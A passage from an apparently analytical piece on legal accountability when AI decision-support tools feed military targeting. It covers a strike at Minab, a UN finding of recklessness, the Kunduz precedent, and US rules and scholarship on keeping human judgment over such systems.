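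|---|---|
| He knew that only civilians were there | War crime, through his own order |
| An analyst warned him that the summary might be incomplete, and he went ahead without asking | Possibly reckless, so open to trial under some laws |
| Nobody warned him, but he had hours to spare and nobody opened the reports | Probably failed to take feasible precautions, so discipline is likelier than trial |
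| An officer checked the reports, but the missing one was on a system he couldn't reach | Probably no personal blame |

The line between recklessness and negligence depends on the court. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians, whereas the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Under the Statute, a genuine mistake of fact can defeat the charge. The analyst who passed on the summary is in a similar position to the commander, although he had less authority to stop the strike. Even in the case in the last row, the state may owe reparation, because another part of its armed forces held the report.

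The Minab strike resembles this case, though no public evidence shows that a language model wrote anything false about the school. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes Maven as running Anthropic's Claude during the war, but the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times blamed stale data and the people who trusted it. One analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019 and logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence, and the officials could not say why. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

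The officials also pointed to decisions made much higher up. Staffs produced target lists in minutes instead of hours, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and it did not review the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, which would make it harder to charge anyone with skipping one. All of this comes from unnamed officials describing an inquiry the Pentagon has not published.

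A UN fact-finding mission went further, concluding on 17 September that the US had acted "recklessly" and that the strike amounted to a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission is not a court and needed only reasonable grounds to believe this. It also attributed awareness of the risk to "the US", whereas a prosecutor would have to show that a particular officer was aware of it to convict that officer. Here the knowledge seems to have been divided among people who did not share it with each other. The nearest American precedent is the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members and brought no criminal charges.

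### Current rules on human judgment

The best-known American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). Developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the people who use them must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. But the directive covers weapons, so a model that drafts a course of action or summarises reports falls largely outside it.

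According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, and no new version appears to have been published. CSIS wants the definition of a weapon system to include the whole chain of software that leads to a strike, which would cover some decision support.

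US targeting doctrine has moved towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April revision of the US targeting manual that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The manual acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

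The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a US initiative that dozens of states have endorsed, covers military AI in general. Endorsing states agree to keep its use within a responsible human chain of command, and to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, so an officer could not be charged with violating it, but it could help to show what a reasonable commander should know about these systems.

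Legal scholars have started to treat decision support as a separate problem. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo (2025) follow such software through the stages of targeting. They argue that speed, scale and automation bias can erode the human judgment that legal precautions require, even though a person formally makes every decision. This matters for command responsibility because the signature at the end of the process proves who made the decision, but not that he verified anything.

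Witnesses gave a similar warning in Washington on 16 September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. They said human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Four of the five witnesses came from human rights groups and research institutes, and the fifth was an ethicist. The commission is a House of Representatives body that can draw attention to a problem but can't pass legislation.

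Any rule on command responsibility will need evidence. Hehir (2026) reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that when journalists and others pressed the Department of War about AI and civilian deaths in strikes on Iraq in 2024, it said it couldn't determine whether anyone had used AI. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose "narrative audits" that turn a commander's reasoning into an accountable record. Such a record would mean little unless officers wrote their reasons before the decision and without the model's help.

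The Pentagon already requires something like this for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a rule, in force since 8 September, under which developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes, must treat it as unverified input, and must record the models and versions they used. No equivalent rule for operational plans appears to be public. For the river crossing, the added record could be one line stating who checked the farm road, when, and against which report.
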